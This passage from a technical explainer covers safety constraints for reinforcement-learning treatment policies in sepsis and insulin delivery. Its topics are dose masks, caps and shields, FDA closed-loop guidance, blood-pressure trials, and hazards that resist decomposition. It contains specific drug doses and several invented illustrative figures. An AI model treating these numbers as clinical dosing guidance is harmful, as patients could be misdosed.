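Tightening the budget from 5% to 2% prevents 30 injuries but leads to ten more deaths. Tightening it to 1% prevents another ten injuries but leads to another 40 deaths. Clinicians and former patients might reject both changes if most of the injuries are lost fingertips, or accept the first if many are fatal or disabling in ways not included in the reward. A team that considered only the injury rate might choose 1% because it sounds safest.

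The team also needs to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. If 20 of 1,000 test patients are injured, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.2% to 3.1%, so the true rate could easily exceed 2%. For the upper end of the interval to fall below 2%, no more than 11 of the 1,000 could be injured. Training to a tighter budget, such as 1%, would leave room for this error, but the last row of the table shows how much benefit patients can lose as a result. Collecting better evidence about the harmful doses may save more lives than lowering the budget to compensate for weak evidence.

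## Blocking individual doses

A per-decision limit, unlike a penalty or a budget for average harm, applies to every dose regardless of its predicted benefit. This also makes errors in the limit serious, because a limit that blocks a necessary dose blocks it every time.

### Masks, caps and shields

Action masking removes blocked doses before the policy chooses, so the policy picks the highest-value dose among those permitted in the patient's state. If the policy instead chooses at random according to a score for each dose, the program sets the score of every blocked dose to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. The AI Clinician used action masking to exclude rarely used doses.

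A cap limits the dose after the policy has chosen it. If the maximum is 0.65 µg/kg/min and the policy chooses 0.80, the output is 0.65. A cap on the rate of change limits how far the new dose can move from the current one, so a patient on 0.30 with a cap of 0.10 can receive between 0.20 and 0.40.

A shield is a separate monitor between the policy and the patient. It tests each recommendation and either passes it on or replaces it.

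| | What it reads | What it does | What has to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | The patient's state and the list of doses | Removes doses before the policy chooses | The rule for which doses are unsafe in which states |
| Cap | The chosen dose and, for a rate cap, the dose now running | Moves the dose to the nearest permitted value | The limit, its units and the record of the running dose |
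| Shield | The chosen dose, recent measurements and sometimes a forecast | Passes the dose or substitutes another | The test or forecast, and the substitute dose |

Any of these checks can fail if its data are wrong. Suppose a nurse has just raised norepinephrine from 0.10 to 0.40 µg/kg/min, but the software still has the old value. If the policy recommends 0.20, the rate cap will allow it as a rise of 0.10, even though it would halve the patient's actual dose.

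### Limits on automatic insulin

Automatic insulin delivery systems have used limits like these for years. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates the dose and a pump delivers it. Most devices combine a continuous background infusion, called basal insulin, with larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and high readings. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L). Glucose below this range, called hypoglycaemia, can cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness.

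Capping the size of each bolus doesn't prevent an overdose, because injected insulin keeps working for hours and successive doses can add up, which doctors call insulin stacking. Suppose the maximum is 5 units and, for simplicity, insulin loses its effect evenly over four hours. Three boluses of 4 units, given one hour apart, are all under the maximum, but just after the third the patient has 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 units still active.

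The remedy is to limit the total insulin still active in the body, known as insulin on board. With a limit of 5 units on that total, the first bolus of 4 units goes ahead, the second can be at most 2 units and the third at most 1.5. The FDA's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) lists this kind of limit among those manufacturers should consider. In the guidance, the total includes what the device has delivered "but the body has not yet responded to". The controller needs a record of every dose. If the patient injects 4 units by hand and doesn't enter them, the calculated total is 4 units too low.

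Many pumps also suspend insulin when glucose is low or is forecast to be low soon. A forecast lets the pump stop earlier, which matters because stopping the infusion has no effect on insulin already under the skin. But a false forecast leaves the patient without insulin they need.

### Fixed rules and forecasts in simulated patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests two shields on insulin policies. The patients were ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, all simulated. The simulators belong to a family whose type 1 diabetes version the FDA accepts for some testing before human trials. Basal insulin was fixed, and every five minutes the policy could recommend a bolus, carbohydrate, both or neither.

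The team trained policies with eight algorithms that constrain expected cost. Each policy learned on one patient and then treated the nine others in the same age group for seven days. Across the types of diabetes tested, seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time in the training patients, but only 74% to 78% in the new ones. Meeting a cost limit in training was therefore weak evidence of safety in a patient who absorbed or responded to insulin differently.

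The first shield used fixed rules:

- Below 70 mg/dL, give carbohydrate and block all boluses.
- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, block all boluses.
- Above 250 mg/dL, force a bolus if less than 2 units of insulin are on board.

The second shield predicted glucose over the next two hours for every combination of the policy's most likely boluses and the available amounts of carbohydrate. It penalised any combination predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL or too high. When glucose was below 60 mg/dL, it favoured carbohydrate and discouraged boluses without using the prediction.

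The table gives the results in type 1 diabetes for three of the algorithms.

| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| | Forecast | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| | Forecast | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
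| PCPO | None | 34.6% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| | Fixed rules | 34.3% | 4.0% | 39.1% |
| | Forecast | 34.9% | 6.2% | 36.9% |

Even for the policies without a shield, the simulator rejected a bolus if glucose was below 70 mg/dL, if less than an hour had passed since the last bolus, or if eight had already been given that day. Low glucose was still common, probably because blocking boluses below 70 mg/dL can't remove insulin given an hour earlier.

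Kwon and colleagues conclude that the forecast works and fixed rules fail. The forecast did give the highest time in range for all eight algorithms in type 1 diabetes, and gains were larger in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where CPO rose from 82.3% to 95.2%. But the verdict on fixed rules depends on how one weighs low glucose against high. International targets for most adults with type 1 diabetes are more than 70% of the time in range and less than 4% below it. If the event percentages are close to shares of time, six of the eight policies met both targets with fixed rules, and none did with the forecast. (They can't be exact shares of time, because the three percentages don't add up to 100.)

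The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of blocking insulin. The fixed rules forced carbohydrate and correction doses as well, and either could have caused the observed swings in glucose. Neither shield could stop the basal infusion, as a pump's suspension feature normally does.

One of the fixed limits was badly scaled. The shield stopped forcing more insulin once 2 units were active in the body, for both a 24 kg child and a 111 kg adult. Per kilogram, that threshold was almost five times as high for the child.

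Blocking bad doses helps only if the policy also produces good ones. The PCPO policy, for example, kept glucose in range about a third of the time with or without a shield.

### What a forecast guarantees

Kwon and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a shield that permits only doses whose forecast glucose stays at or above 70 + ε for the next two hours. If, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than ε during that time, then real glucose stays at or above 70 with at least the same probability.

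With a threshold of 80 mg/dL, the margin ε is 10 mg/dL. The team justify this as roughly twice the forecast's typical error, which they put at 4.4 mg/dL. However, they report much larger average errors in type 1 diabetes: 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. All three exceed the margin, so the proof offers these patients little assurance.

Even an accurate forecast can mislead if the designer measures its reliability across all doses. Suppose it wrongly clears 5% of dangerous doses, and 90 of the 100 doses it checks for a very unstable patient are dangerous. It would clear the ten safe doses and four or five dangerous ones, so nearly a third of the cleared doses would be dangerous.

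The forecast shield was also less strict than a true mask. It subtracted 5, 10 or 15 points from the policy's score for an unsafe action, whichever worked best for each algorithm. Subtracting 5 divides the odds of choosing that action by about 148, so a policy that would have chosen an unsafe bolus 99.9% of the time would still choose it 87% of the time. Subtracting 15 would reduce this to about one time in 3,000. A designer who needs an absolute limit should set the unsafe action's score to minus infinity.

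The shield intervened in 28% of PPO-Lag's decisions, or about 80 times a day. A monitor that acts this often is part of the controller, so the team should test the two together.

### Training with the limit

A limit applied only after training changes the dose given but not what the policy has learned. During training, the value of the current dose includes the value of the best dose available at the next step. Without the limit in training, that best dose may be one the limit will later block.

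Suppose a patient is receiving 0.10 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and 30% of similar patients deteriorate within four hours. The policy can keep the dose at 0.10 or raise it to 0.20 now. Patients who deteriorate will need 0.40, but a cap limits increases to 0.10 per step. The survival figures below are invented.

| | Stays stable (70%) | Deteriorates (30%), no cap | Deteriorates (30%), with cap | Overall, no cap | Overall, with cap |
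|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 0.10 | 90% | 75% | 45% | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| Raise to 0.20 | 88% | 75% | 65% | 84.1% | 81.1% |

A policy trained without the cap keeps the dose at 0.10 because it can make a large increase later. When the hospital adds the cap, the policy still keeps the dose at 0.10, and the dose can then no longer rise fast enough for patients who deteriorate. A policy trained with the cap raises the dose early. Under the same cap, 46 more patients in every 1,000 die with the first policy than with the second.

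To train with a limit, the designer has to apply it both when the policy chooses a dose and when the program calculates the value of the next state. The state must also include whatever the limit depends on. Kwon and colleagues gave their policies the number of boluses used that day and the time since the last one, so a policy could learn to save a bolus for dinner. For a sepsis policy with a rate cap, the state must include the current dose.

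Past records make this harder because doctors did not follow the cap. The records may contain few severely ill patients whose dose rose slowly, so the program would have to extrapolate the outcomes of the treatment courses that the cap produces.

Another mistake is to credit the outcome to the wrong dose. If the policy selects 0.40, the shield lowers it to 0.20 and the program records the outcome under 0.40, the policy may learn that 0.40 is harmless. Removing the shield would then be dangerous.

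Adding a limit during deployment is still useful because a hospital can change it without retraining the policy, and separate software can catch faults in the policy's own code. The safest arrangement is to train with the limit and keep an independent check on the output. Kwon and colleagues did not train any policy with either shield, so their results don't show how much training with one would have helped. Some of the high glucose under the fixed rules may have occurred because the policies had never learned to plan around blocked boluses.

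### A rate limit for norepinephrine

A cap of 0.10 µg/kg/min per step, meant to prevent sudden dose changes, can be lethal when steps last four hours. Suppose a patient who is receiving no vasopressor collapses just after a decision and needs 0.50 µg/kg/min. The first increase comes four hours later, and the fifth, which reaches 0.50, comes after 20 hours. Even if the first increase is immediate, the dose takes 16 hours to reach 0.50. Norepinephrine acts within minutes, and a patient may not survive even one hour of severely low blood pressure.

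The same number has a very different meaning with shorter steps.

| Time between decisions | Longest delay from 0 to 0.50 | Largest rise in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 20 hours | 0.10 |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 0.40 |
| 15 minutes | 75 minutes | 1.60 |

With 15-minute steps, a cap on each dose change prevents a single large jump but allows the dose to climb very high in four hours. A designer should set two limits, one on the size of each change and one on the total change over a stated time, and write both in hours or minutes instead of steps.

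Shortening the steps doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a policy trained on four-hour averages has not learned what happens 15 minutes after a change. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual transition model leaves out the length of the interval, so it treats a dose the same however long it is given. The FDA raises a similar concern about fixed dosing rules. If a clinical study adjusted an infusion once an hour and a device applies the same rules more often, the manufacturer should consider how the faster updates affect safety.

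The cap also conflicts with the five dose bands in Jia and colleagues' policy. The top band has a median of 0.786 µg/kg/min, and every dose in the band below is under 0.45. Moving between 0.786 and the band below changes the dose by more than 0.33, so under a cap of 0.10 no patient could reach the top dose, and a patient already receiving it could never move to a lower one. The policy would need more closely spaced doses before anyone could use such a cap.

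A four-hour policy is better suited to planned changes than to emergencies. It could recommend a blood-pressure target and a range of doses, and let the nurse adjust the drug minute by minute, as nurses already do. If the policy does recommend exact doses, the cap needs an emergency exception. For example, clinicians might allow a rise of 0.10 every five minutes while MAP is below 55 mm Hg on two separate readings and a doctor has confirmed shock. The dose could rise from zero to 0.50 in 20 to 25 minutes under this exception.

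The second reading matters because a kinked or badly positioned arterial line can show a false low pressure, and the exception removes the protection against a sudden overdose. The exception should end automatically when the pressure recovers. Clinicians also need an exception for dose reductions. A patient whose pressure rises to 120 mm Hg on a dose of 0.50 should not have to wait most of a day for the dose to come down.

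### When no dose is permitted

Strict limits can together exclude every dose. In the earlier example, a patient with a MAP of 100 is on 0.80 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. One rule requires a dose of 0.65 or less, but the rate cap requires at least 0.70.

The software must do something, and an unplanned response can be worse than breaking either rule. If the program treats an empty list as zero, it stops the vasopressor. Zero is often a safe substitute for an insulin bolus, at least for a short time, but not for norepinephrine. The FDA gives a similar example for anaesthesia machines, which should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in air.

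Before anyone uses the policy, a program can check every combination of running dose and blood-pressure range, if the number of doses is limited, and report those with no permitted dose. It should also check whether a permitted dose could lead to such a combination at the next step. In this example, 0.65 is always within reach from a running dose of 0.75 or less, so a maximum dose of 0.75 would ensure that these two rules always leave a permitted dose. But that maximum would deny a higher dose to a patient in very deep shock, so clinicians may prefer to keep the gap and plan for it.

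There are several ways to plan for it:

- Rank the limits in advance. If clinicians put the rate cap first, the dose falls to 0.70 now and to 0.65 or below at the next step.
- Choose the dose that breaks the limits by the smallest clinically weighted amount.
- Keep the present dose for a fixed, short time and call a doctor.
- Make no recommendation and explain why, if a doctor is already choosing the doses.

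Ranking the limits is the easiest option to check, but a ranking is harder to agree on when the limits reflect conflicting clinical needs. Keeping the present dose is sensible only if that dose was safe to begin with and somebody can respond in time.

Kwon and colleagues' forecast shield has a less obvious form of the problem because it checks only the boluses to which the policy assigns the highest probability. If all of these fail, the shield lowers their scores but does not change the scores of the unchecked boluses. As described, it could therefore make an unchecked dose more likely. A strict version would block every unchecked dose and switch to a safe default if no checked dose passed.

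### Rules for devices that adjust treatment automatically

The FDA's guidance covers devices that automatically adjust treatment based on measurements they take from the patient. Its examples include insulin systems and systems that adjust fluids or vasoactive drugs according to blood pressure. The guidance doesn't cover a sepsis policy that only advises a doctor, but it would if the policy were connected to a pump. Zhao argues that more immediate and irreversible actions should require more evidence. Connecting the policy to a pump would make its actions more immediate and harder to reverse.

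The non-binding guidance recommends that manufacturers consider setting a maximum and minimum dose, and limiting the total dose over time, the rate of change, and how far the controlled measurement may overshoot its target. For drugs, the maximum rate and total should agree with the labelling. Manufacturers should then test the device under the worst conditions they can reasonably foresee, including sensor failures and patients who respond unusually.

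Much of the guidance concerns what happens when automatic control fails. It recommends following IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers, or an equivalent method. The standard defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. For example, if a sensor comes loose, the device might continue at a predetermined rate and sound an alarm.

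A fallback mode that depends on a person must allow for that person's response time. The user must be able to take over without obstruction. They also need to see why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how the vital signs have changed. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter what they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, a limit on insulin on board would be applied to the wrong total.

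Any device that caps doses should also warn the user when it has delivered its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. A patient whose norepinephrine stays at the limit while MAP remains at 50 mm Hg needs a doctor, even though the software is working as specified.

Successful blood-pressure control can hide deterioration too. If a device keeps MAP at 65 mm Hg by steadily raising the vasopressor dose, the blood-pressure alarm never sounds, even though the patient is getting sicker. The FDA therefore recommends showing current and past doses, with alarms where necessary. For norepinephrine, an alarm might sound when the dose has doubled in two hours, whatever the blood pressure.

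Insulin controllers also face binding rules. In 2019, the FDA created a separate class for interoperable automated glycaemic controllers, which work with sensors and pumps from other manufacturers. The special controls for this class require clinical data that represent the intended users, and evidence that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the other devices.

The closed-loop guidance gives few details about learned controllers. It calls for manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it and whether the training patients represent the intended ones, and it advises them to discuss the design and test plan with the FDA before applying. If a policy were trained on one simulated adult, as in the insulin study, its manufacturer would find it hard to show that the training represented the intended patients, even if the policy had a strict shield.

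## Clinical hazards that do not divide into separate requirements

Penalties, harm budgets and dose limits each control a hazard that someone has already stated separately. Teams usually get such statements by decomposition, which replaces one broad safety requirement with several narrower ones that together ensure it. (ISO 26262 uses the same word for giving one requirement to two parts.) Decomposition depends on three conditions:

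- The system has parts whose functions stay the same, so each part can have its own requirement.
- Someone can recognise each hazard from the available data.
- Meeting all the narrower requirements ensures the broad one.

An infusion pump meets these conditions well. The requirement to "deliver the drug safely" becomes a limit on flow-rate error, an alarm for a blocked line and a minimum battery life. Engineers can test each of these on a bench, and a pump that passes will deliver what the nurse has set. Habli and colleagues observe that critical medical software has mostly performed tightly defined tasks like this, while clinicians interpreted the patient's condition. A sepsis policy takes over part of that interpretation. Habli and colleagues consider the policy's intended function too diverse, and too poorly understood by both developers and clinicians, to specify fully.

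### Requirements for a system without stable parts

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay and colleagues argue that machine learning can eliminate the separate components to which safety requirements apply. A conventional self-driving car has separate components for detecting the lane and planning a path. In end-to-end learning, one neural network converts sensor data directly into steering commands. Researchers may find units inside the network that seem to detect lanes, but retraining it on slightly different data can change that structure arbitrarily, so a requirement for the "lane detector" would have nothing stable to apply to. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend that the standard allow machine learning only within individual components.

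The AI Clinician is end-to-end in this sense. A doctor might judge whether the patient is short of fluid, choose a target pressure and then choose the doses. The AI Clinician maps 48 variables directly to a pair of doses, and no part of it is designed to assess fluid status. Its developers also trained 500 versions, each with its own grouping of patients, so a requirement written for a group in one version would not carry over to another.

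One reply is to place requirements on the policy's behaviour instead of its parts. Jia and colleagues' requirement on sudden dose changes applies to any policy because testers can check it from the doses alone. Salay and colleagues accept that engineers can state a learned component's high-level requirements completely and trace them to hazards. Engineers can also use partial specifications. For example, if every pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, a program can reject any taller detection. A "safety envelope" can restrict the component to behaviours that engineers know to be safe. About 40% of the standard's techniques for individual software components don't apply to machine learning, but most of those that apply unchanged treat the component as a black box.

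The reply solves the problem of missing parts. But a behavioural requirement works only if a tester can recognise bad behaviour from the outside. Salay and colleagues warn that rules alone may never fully define some categories, such as "pedestrian", and "has had too much fluid" may be another such category. A partial specification could reject 20 litres of fluid in four hours, but most harmful mistakes look much more like ordinary treatment.

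### When the safe pressure depends on the patient

Suppose a policy must treat any MAP below 55 mm Hg and must never give high-dose vasopressor when MAP is above 95. A man with sepsis has also had a brain haemorrhage, and the arteries in his brain have gone into spasm. His doctors keep his MAP at 105 with 0.70 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine to push blood through them. Another patient, a woman with a urinary infection, has a MAP of 54, but she is awake, her lactate is normal and she is passing plenty of urine. Under these rules, the policy would lower his dose, which could cause a stroke, and start her on a drug she may not need.

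Festor and colleagues looked for patterns like these in all four of their penalised scenarios by measuring how much each patient feature helped predict the doctor's "unsafe" decision.

| Scenario | What predicted the "unsafe" decision | The team's suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very low pressure, little or no treatment | Low SOFA and lactate, no sedation, little fluid so far | Doctors tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well |
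| High pressure, high-dose vasopressor | High SOFA, high urine output | Staff left a high dose running by mistake after the patient no longer needed it |
| Low pressure and low central venous pressure, no fluid | Low SOFA, low urine output, low fluid balance | The patients were less ill, but many probably needed fluid |
| Normal pressure, fluid overload, maximum fluid | High fluid balance, low urine output | Doctors gave fluid because the patient was passing little urine |

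The same kind of label therefore covers reasonable judgement in one row and probable error in another. A penalty treats them alike.

The SOFA results are weaker evidence than they look because SOFA adds points for vasopressor use. Untreated patients will therefore tend to have lower scores even if their other organs are no healthier, and the high scores of patients on high doses are partly due to the doses themselves. The low lactate is better evidence that some untreated patients were coping, because it doesn't depend on how SOFA is scored.

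Clinicians don't agree on the thresholds, so Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison of doctors and the AI Clinician over a range of blood pressures. In MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026), *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, 12 of 18 consultants interviewed about intensive care in Edinburgh gave 65 mm Hg as their standard target for mean arterial pressure.

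### What the blood-pressure trials found

Three large randomised trials have compared blood pressure targets. *The surviving sepsis campaign*, a review of research priorities, summarises the French trial, SEPSISPAM. *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level Treatment Effects* gives the main result of the British 65 trial, published in JAMA in 2020. *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) reports the Japanese trial, OPTPRESS.

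| Trial | Patients | Targets compared (mm Hg) | Deaths | Patients with chronic high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEPSISPAM | Septic shock | 80–85 and 65–70 | No difference | Fewer needed dialysis with the higher target |
| 65 | Aged 65 or over, low pressure from widened blood vessels | 60–65 and usual care | 2.85 percentage points lower with the lower target (95% interval: 6.75 lower to 1.05 higher) | Fewer died with the lower target |
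| OPTPRESS | Aged 65 or over, septic shock | 80–85 and 65–70 | 39.3% with the higher target, 28.6% with the lower | No benefit from the higher target |

The last column suggests that adding one more variable may not fix the threshold. People who normally have high blood pressure seem the obvious candidates for a higher target, and SEPSISPAM gave some support for this. The 65 trial instead favoured a lower target for them, but Smith notes in a JournalFeed summary that this result was not corrected for the number of subgroups tested, so it may be due to chance.

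The trials don't settle the average target either. Singer and Vincent (2026), in *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, object that bedside staff mostly missed the targets and that only SEPSISPAM clearly separated its two groups. In the 65 trial, the groups' mean pressures differed by only about 6 mm Hg (66.7 and 72.6). Singer and Vincent also object to pooling young and old patients, or those with and without high blood pressure. The review *Vasopressor Therapy* suggests that SEPSISPAM found no difference because some patients in the high group didn't need such a high pressure, while some in the low group did.

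OPTPRESS is harder to dismiss, because the higher blood pressure target increased deaths by 10.7 percentage points (95% interval 2.6 to 18.9). The safety committee stopped the trial early, which can exaggerate an effect. Patients in the high group also received a median of 15.6 mg of norepinephrine in 72 hours, compared with 9.6 mg in the other group, and almost three times as much vasopressin. The extra drugs may have caused the harm, rather than the pressure itself. Requiring a higher pressure also means requiring more drug, so a team can't judge the two separately.

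Changing guidance can make a fixed rule obsolete. A reward that penalises every MAP reading below 65 mm Hg, like one described earlier, would penalise a reading of 62 in a 70-year-old, even though the Surviving Sepsis Campaign now suggests a range of 60 to 65 for patients that age.

### When two requirements conflict

A 70 kg man with severe heart failure develops septic shock, and his MAP is 52 mm Hg. One requirement is to give fluid to a patient with low pressure, and the Campaign's usual starting volume for him would be at least 2.1 litres. Another is to avoid giving large amounts of fluid to a patient with heart failure, because a weak heart can't pump it on and it collects in the lungs. Festor and colleagues list this second hazard among those a finished system should also cover.

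A fixed ranking can resolve a conflict between a maximum dose and a rate cap, but here the right order varies between patients. Suppose 60% of patients with heart failure and low blood pressure are short of fluid, and a litre raises their chance of survival by 8 percentage points. The other 40% already have fluid in their lungs, and a litre lowers their chance by 15 points.

| Rule | Average change in survival |
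|---|---|
| Low pressure takes priority: everyone receives the litre | −1.2 points |
| Heart failure takes priority: nobody receives it | 0 |
| Only patients who are short of fluid receive it | +4.8 points |

Both fixed rankings lose most of the possible benefit. To do better, the policy needs data showing which patients are short of fluid. The Campaign suggests using dynamic tests, such as raising the patient's legs and measuring whether the heart pumps more blood. Festor and colleagues had only central venous pressure to judge this by.

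The right treatment may also be missing from the policy's possible actions. If a patient's heart is weak and his organs still lack blood after adequate fluid and blood pressure support, the Campaign suggests a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. The AI Clinician's 25 actions contain only fluid and vasopressor doses, so it could satisfy every requirement on those doses and still be unable to recommend that drug.

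### When acceptable doses add up to harm

A patient who receives 200 mL of fluid an hour and passes 60 mL of urine an hour gains 140 mL an hour. Over 72 hours that comes to about 10 litres, enough to flood the lungs and swell the tissues. Festor and colleagues' overload scenario begins above 240 mL an hour, so none of these doses counts as unsafe. The same dose at hour 73 would not count as unsafe either, despite the fluid already accumulated.

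Doctors can end up giving more fluid to patients who are already overloaded by responding sensibly to one problem at a time. In the feature analysis, low urine output predicted maximum fluid in these patients. Festor and colleagues describe this as a common response that may be harmful and may not improve blood flow to the kidneys.

A limit on total fluid, like the limit on active insulin, would need to account for how much the patient is losing. A cap of 10 litres would deny fluid to someone who has lost 6 litres through severe diarrhoea. The recorded balance may also be wrong. If a patient loses an unrecorded 800 mL a day through skin and breath, her calculated balance is 2.4 litres too high after three days.

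A cap also can't remove fluid that the patient already has. After the acute phase of septic shock, the Campaign suggests actively removing it, starting with drugs that increase urine output. A policy whose lowest fluid dose is zero can at most stop giving fluid.

Low pressure may also do harm that accumulates. In *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, a later analysis of 442 OPTPRESS patients, both the time spent below a threshold and the depth of the shortfall predicted death, most clearly for thresholds from 65 to 80 mm Hg. But when doctors in the same trial aimed for 80 to 85, more patients died. The sickest patients probably spend longest below any threshold, whatever their doctors do, so a cumulative cost learned from these records could penalise every hour below 80 and push the policy towards the more dangerous target.

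### When doing nothing is also dangerous

A treatment policy for septic shock has no safe state to fall back on, because withholding or stopping a vasopressor can be hazardous. Wieruszewski and Jozwiak (2026), in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock*, warn that critically low blood pressure risks irreversible organ injury, circulatory collapse and death. They add that no formal recommendation covers how quickly to reach the target pressure. A team that wants to forbid delay therefore has no agreed time limit to use.

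When there is no safe state, the requirements to avoid unnecessary treatment and to avoid missed treatment limit each other. Suppose a model scores each patient's need for a vasopressor. The scores for patients who need the drug and the scores for those who don't form two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart.

| Cut-off | Unnecessary treatment, among patients who don't need it | Missed treatment, among patients who need it |
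|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1% | 63% |
| Midway between the centres | 16% | 16% |
| Lenient | 63% | 1% |

No cut-off keeps both errors at 1%, because that would require the centres to be about 4.7 standard deviations apart. If one group of engineers worked on reducing unnecessary treatment and another on reducing missed treatment, each could meet its own requirement only by making the other's impossible to meet. The team has to set the two limits together, after deciding how many missed treatments are as bad as one unnecessary treatment.

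### When the deciding fact is not in the record

An 84-year-old man has worsening septic shock. At 10:00 he and his family agree with the doctor that staff will keep him comfortable and not start vasopressors. The doctor writes this in a free-text note, which the policy does not read. At noon his MAP is 48 mm Hg and the policy recommends norepinephrine at 0.25 µg/kg/min. That recommendation could be correct for a patient with the same measurements who wanted full treatment, but it is wrong for this man, and no test on the variables the policy reads could reveal the error.

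The same gap affects training. Suppose 20% of untreated patients with low pressure have chosen comfort care, and 95% of them die. The other 80% are well enough to cope, and 20% of them die. Overall mortality without treatment is then 35%. If 25% of comparable treated patients die, treatment appears to reduce mortality by 10 percentage points, even though it increases mortality by 5 points among patients who want full treatment. Festor and colleagues say that the end-of-life patients left in their data would have inflated the count of unsafe decisions by doctors and distorted what the policy learned.

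Excluding these patients at the start is not enough, because the decision often comes later. The Campaign suggests discussing goals of care within 72 hours, the same period that the AI Clinician's records cover. The Campaign found too little evidence to recommend any standard criterion for identifying who needs the discussion, so a designer can't reliably infer the decision from age and test results.

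### How far better data and finer rules can go

Each of these cases could be seen as a missing variable or an unfinished rule. Designers can remove the upper pressure limit for patients diagnosed with brain haemorrhage, use a running total to detect fluid overload, and have hospitals add a field for limits on treatment. Festor and colleagues present their four scenarios as a start and their method as a framework for adding more.

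Some of the missing information already exists at the bedside. MacKay and colleagues used minute-by-minute blood-pressure readings and counted five consecutive minutes below target as an episode of low pressure. A four-hour average would miss many of these episodes. If a patient spends 20 minutes at 45 mm Hg and the rest of the period at 70, the average is 68.

Better analysis could also personalise thresholds. *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level Treatment Effects* uses the 65 trial to explore how the effect of a lower target varies between patients. *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025) reanalyses SEPSISPAM to examine how responses vary and whether a patient's early course can guide the choice of target. Both use randomised comparisons, so doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a target are much less of a problem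 than in ordinary records.

This approach will probably resolve many cases, especially where the fact is easy to record and the right response is clear. Setting personal thresholds will take far more evidence. OPTPRESS needed an estimated 376 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in mortality. Five yes-or-no features, such as heart failure and chronic high blood pressure, divide patients into 32 kinds. Running a trial of that size for each kind would take about 24,000 patients, whereas the three pressure trials together enrolled nearly 4,000. Statistical models that pool data from similar patients can need fewer, but they rely on assumptions about how the features combine.

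More detailed rules also create new conflicts. Ten exceptions form 45 pairs, and clinicians would have to check what happens when both exceptions in a pair apply. Collecting more data won't establish what a patient wants treatment to achieve, so someone has to ask the patient and record the answer.

### What a team can do about the rest

The team can keep the broad requirement for the whole system and test the policy, screen and staff together. For example, it could require that no more patients develop fluid overload than under current care. This covers harm that no single component causes. But a failed test won't show which part to change, and the team can't fully test the requirement before the system is in use. If everyone is responsible for the requirement, nobody may act on it, so one person should have the authority to suspend the policy.

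Habli and colleagues describe another problem with relying on the doctor. The advice adds little if the doctor works out the treatment independently, but a doctor who accepts it without doing so provides little protection against bad advice.

Another option is to exclude patients with brain haemorrhage, severe heart failure or limits on treatment. These exclusions are simple to state and remove some of the worst conflicts, but they also remove many patients. In OPTPRESS, 17% of patients had chronic heart failure. An exclusion works only if staff know about the condition, and a patient's eligibility can change from one day to the next. The software should therefore check eligibility before every recommendation, not just on admission.

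Adding history to the state, such as total fluid, hours below the target and the recent direction of the vasopressor dose, helps with accumulated harm. But it leaves fewer records for each state. Dividing each of the AI Clinician's 750 groups into three bands of total fluid, for example, would make 2,250 groups, with a third as many records in each on average. The history would also omit any fluid losses that nobody measured.

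The policy can abstain, making no recommendation when its uncertainty is too high. Festor and colleagues suggest combining a system's estimate of its own uncertainty with explicit safety rules. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations would be harmful, and the policy abstains in 100 cases, including 30 of the harmful ones. Of the 900 recommendations it still makes, 20 are harmful, so the rate falls from 5% to 2.2%.

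Those 20 may be the hardest to catch, because the policy's confidence was high. The man receiving comfort care may have measurements like those of hundreds of past patients, which would keep the policy's estimated uncertainty low. Abstention also leaves doctors to treat the most unusual patients without the policy's advice. These patients still need a dose, so the screen should show immediately that the policy has abstained and keep showing the current treatment. If doctors have come to rely on the policy, the team should test how quickly and how well those doctors decide without it.

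A more direct remedy is to require the doctor to enter the intended pressure range and any limit on treatment before the policy gives advice. For the man with the brain haemorrhage, the doctor might enter a range of 100 to 110 mm Hg, and for the 84-year-old, an instruction not to start vasopressors. The team can then write a testable requirement that the policy shall not recommend more vasopressor when pressure is above the stated range, or any treatment the doctor has ruled out.

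This gives up the AI Clinician's freedom from an arbitrary pressure target, which Habli and colleagues count among its potential benefits. It also depends on doctors choosing the value carefully, and many may leave it at 65 if the screen already shows that number. The entry should therefore start blank and expire after a set time, perhaps 12 hours, or sooner if the patient's condition changes sharply. Even a carefully chosen target can be wrong, since the trials leave the best one uncertain.

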